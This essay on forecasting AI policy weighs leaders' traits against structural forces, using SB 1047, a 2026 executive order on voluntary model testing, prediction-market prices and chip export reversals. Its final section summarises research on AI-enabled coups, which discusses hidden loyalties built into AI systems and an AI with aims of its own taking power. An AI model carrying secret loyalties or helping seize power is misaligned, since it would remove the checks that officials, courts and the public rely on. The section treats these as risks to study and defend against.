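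Some forecasters have reasoned from a politician's ambitions. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety precautions from developers of the largest AI models. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* asked why a Manifold market put the chance of a veto at about 50% when the base rate was about 15%. One reply pointed out that Gavin Newsom wanted to be president and would take personal responsibility for the decision. Newsom vetoed the bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The adjustment from 15% to 50% improved the forecast, but it relied on a career incentive that many governors share rather than a trait peculiar to Newsom.

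Federal statutes depend less on one person. On 25 April 2026, the price on the betting site Polymarket implied a 27% chance of an American AI safety law before 2027, according to Orrery (2026). The implied chance had risen by ten points in a week, but with only $12,500 of visible bids and offers, small bets could have caused much of the rise. Congress had not passed such a law by the November midterms.

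Scenario writers often treat the president as a generic officeholder. In *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the American president has no name and mostly reacts to briefings, leaks and China's progress. The story's ending depends on whether a committee of company executives and officials votes 6–4 to continue or to slow down. China's leader prefers manufacturing and is suspicious of software companies, but competition with the United States soon makes him set these views aside. This approach is close to the structural view. It suits a story about where the technology might lead, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular president will sign a particular order.

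### Trump's order on testing AI models

A forecaster can be right about a policy's direction and wrong about its date, as an executive order from mid-2026 shows. In early May, newspapers reported that the White House was considering a federal review of AI models before release. On Kalshi, the chance that Trump would order one before 2027 rose from 37% to 66% on 5 May and fell to 48% the next day, according to Octagon AI (2026). Anthropic had recently developed Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and any president would have worried about such models becoming widely available.

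The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March (Fortune, 2026), telephoned Trump that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, although the draft explicitly ruled one out.

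Accounts of the decision support both the trait view and the adviser view. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation." Semafor reported that industry figures succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. It named Elon Musk as one of those industry figures, but PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly disputed having pressed for the delay. Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted Trump to sign the order.

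Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that AI policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last." A week later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that companies could choose to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts proposed 90 days. The lobbying delayed the order and may have weakened it, but did not stop it.

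The table compares Kalshi's prices on 9 May with what happened, assuming that a voluntary review satisfied the terms of the contract.

| Deadline for the order | Price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 June 2026 | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| Before 1 July 2026 | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| Before 1 January 2027 | 55% | Yes | 0.20 |

If Trump had signed on 21 May as planned, the error on the first contract would have been 0.67, and the errors on the other two would have been the same. The traders' good result for May was largely due to a postponement that few of them could have foreseen.

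The prices also imply a forecast of timing, with an 18% chance of an order in May, 20% in June, 17% in the second half of the year and 45% of no order in 2026. Writing out a forecast like this makes it harder to mistake a delayed order for one that will never come.

A different definition would have changed the answer again. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Trump's June order would not count as a mandate, because companies can refuse to take part.

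### Timing, reversals and delays

Two leaders can favour the same policy in the long run and still be very different to forecast. In this invented example, each president sometimes bans a chip sale and sometimes allows it. The long-run share of time in which sales are legal is

share = monthly chance of lifting a ban ÷ (monthly chance of lifting a ban + monthly chance of restoring it).

| | Changeable president | Steady president |
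|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of lifting a ban | 10% | 2% |
| Monthly chance of restoring it | 5% | 1% |
| Long-run share of time with legal sales | 67% | 67% |
| Chance that a ban ends within three months | 27% | 6% |

Which of the two presidents is in office would change the answer to a question with a three-month deadline, but not to one about the next decade. Structural forces and the governing party's views are often the best guide to the long-run share. A leader's temperament and staff may better indicate how quickly policy moves. Trump's 2025 restriction on the H20 chip lasted about three months, which suggests a high monthly rate of policy change, though one episode can't establish it.

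Approval of a sale may therefore not last. After the H200 decision, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations warned that China might ask for Blackwell next, but also that controls could return if Trump's attitude to China changed. Eleven months later, his administration tightened the rules on rented chips but left direct H200 sales legal. A forecaster who had asked only whether policy would "reverse" would have struggled to score that result.

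Reversals also have warning signs. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Trump's announcement followed weeks of talks with advisers. During such talks, a forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance that policy will change in the next few months, even without knowing which side will win.

A policy that fails in one legal form may return in another. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill (Tene, 2025, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*). That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The annual State of AI report had predicted an order banning state AI laws and a Supreme Court ruling against it. The prediction was broadly right about what Trump would attempt, though his order did not try to cancel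 the laws directly. The predicted ruling depended on judges and could take years.

Forecasters also need to allow for the time between a leader's decision and its effects. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a president will approve a sale, a 60% chance that the agencies will then issue the licences before the deadline, and a 50% chance that the buyer's government will then let the chips in. The chance of a delivery is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. Howard Lutnick's reported delay over Megaspeed in 2026 shows why licensing needs its own probability even when the president has apparently agreed.

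Advisers enter the formula the same way leaders do. For example, an adviser who opposes a new rule might have a 70% chance of still being in the post at the deadline. If the president has a 20% chance of adopting the rule if the adviser stays and a 60% chance if the adviser leaves, the overall chance is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. But advisers can remain influential after they leave government. Events in May 2026 showed that Sacks's influence had not ended in March. If the adviser in this example would also remain influential, so that the chance of adoption after a departure is only 30%, the overall chance falls to 23%.

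### Could AI make leaders less dependent on officials?

All these estimates assume that leaders will still need other people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could change this. It covers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

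*AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators currently need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run a government. These people can refuse an order, delay it or warn others. If AI systems could do their work and always obeyed the leader, that check would disappear. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people trust, and that a few senior officials or company leaders could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

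Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If AI reduced the number to three, the chance would be about 86%. Real officials watch one another, so both refusal and obedience can spread, but a leader who needs fewer people generally has fewer chances to fail.

The same change would affect ordinary policy. The choice between the same two candidates matters more when the winner can change policy more, as in the simple model of leader filtration.

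Some leaders would be much more dangerous than others with this power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They fear that such people could do lasting harm with advanced technology, and consider ways to reduce their influence. If such people are also unusually eager for power, as Althaus and Baumann think, they will be more common among leaders than in the general population.

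That argument is based on leaders who were responsible for catastrophes, which makes their traits look more decisive than they may have been. Stalin and Mao also rose through revolution and civil war, which removed many of the institutions that could have stopped them. Biographers may also infer sadism from the atrocities they are trying to explain, which would make the argument circular. To measure the danger, researchers would need to know how many leaders had similar traits and did relatively little harm.

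The main objection to the claim about officials is that the leader would depend on AI systems and their suppliers instead. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to control them. A system with aims of its own might then take power. The leader would also need data centres, electricity and engineers, so the companies and technicians who supplied them could gain some of the influence that officials had lost. If this objection is right, the outcome could still be bad, but the leader's own traits might not determine it.

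Officials also have power that doesn't come from their labour. An AI system could have drafted Megaspeed's listing in minutes, but the law would still have required the Commerce Department to publish it. AI would have changed little in that dispute unless Trump had been willing to bypass the law.

Capable AI might also help legislators, courts and journalists find a leader's abuses faster than they do now, provided the leader did not control the best models. Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misuse, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and access to advanced systems for several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. If governments adopted these measures, AI could make officials more productive without removing their ability to refuse orders.

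The argument justifies only a small adjustment to a forecast about the next year or two, because officials still sign licences, command troops and publish rules. Over a longer period, a forecaster can watch for governments replacing staff with systems controlled by a single office, relying on one supplier, or denying courts and legislatures access to the systems' records. Any of these would be a reason to widen the gap between the probabilities of a policy under different leaders, and to rely less on how often officials restrained leaders in the past.
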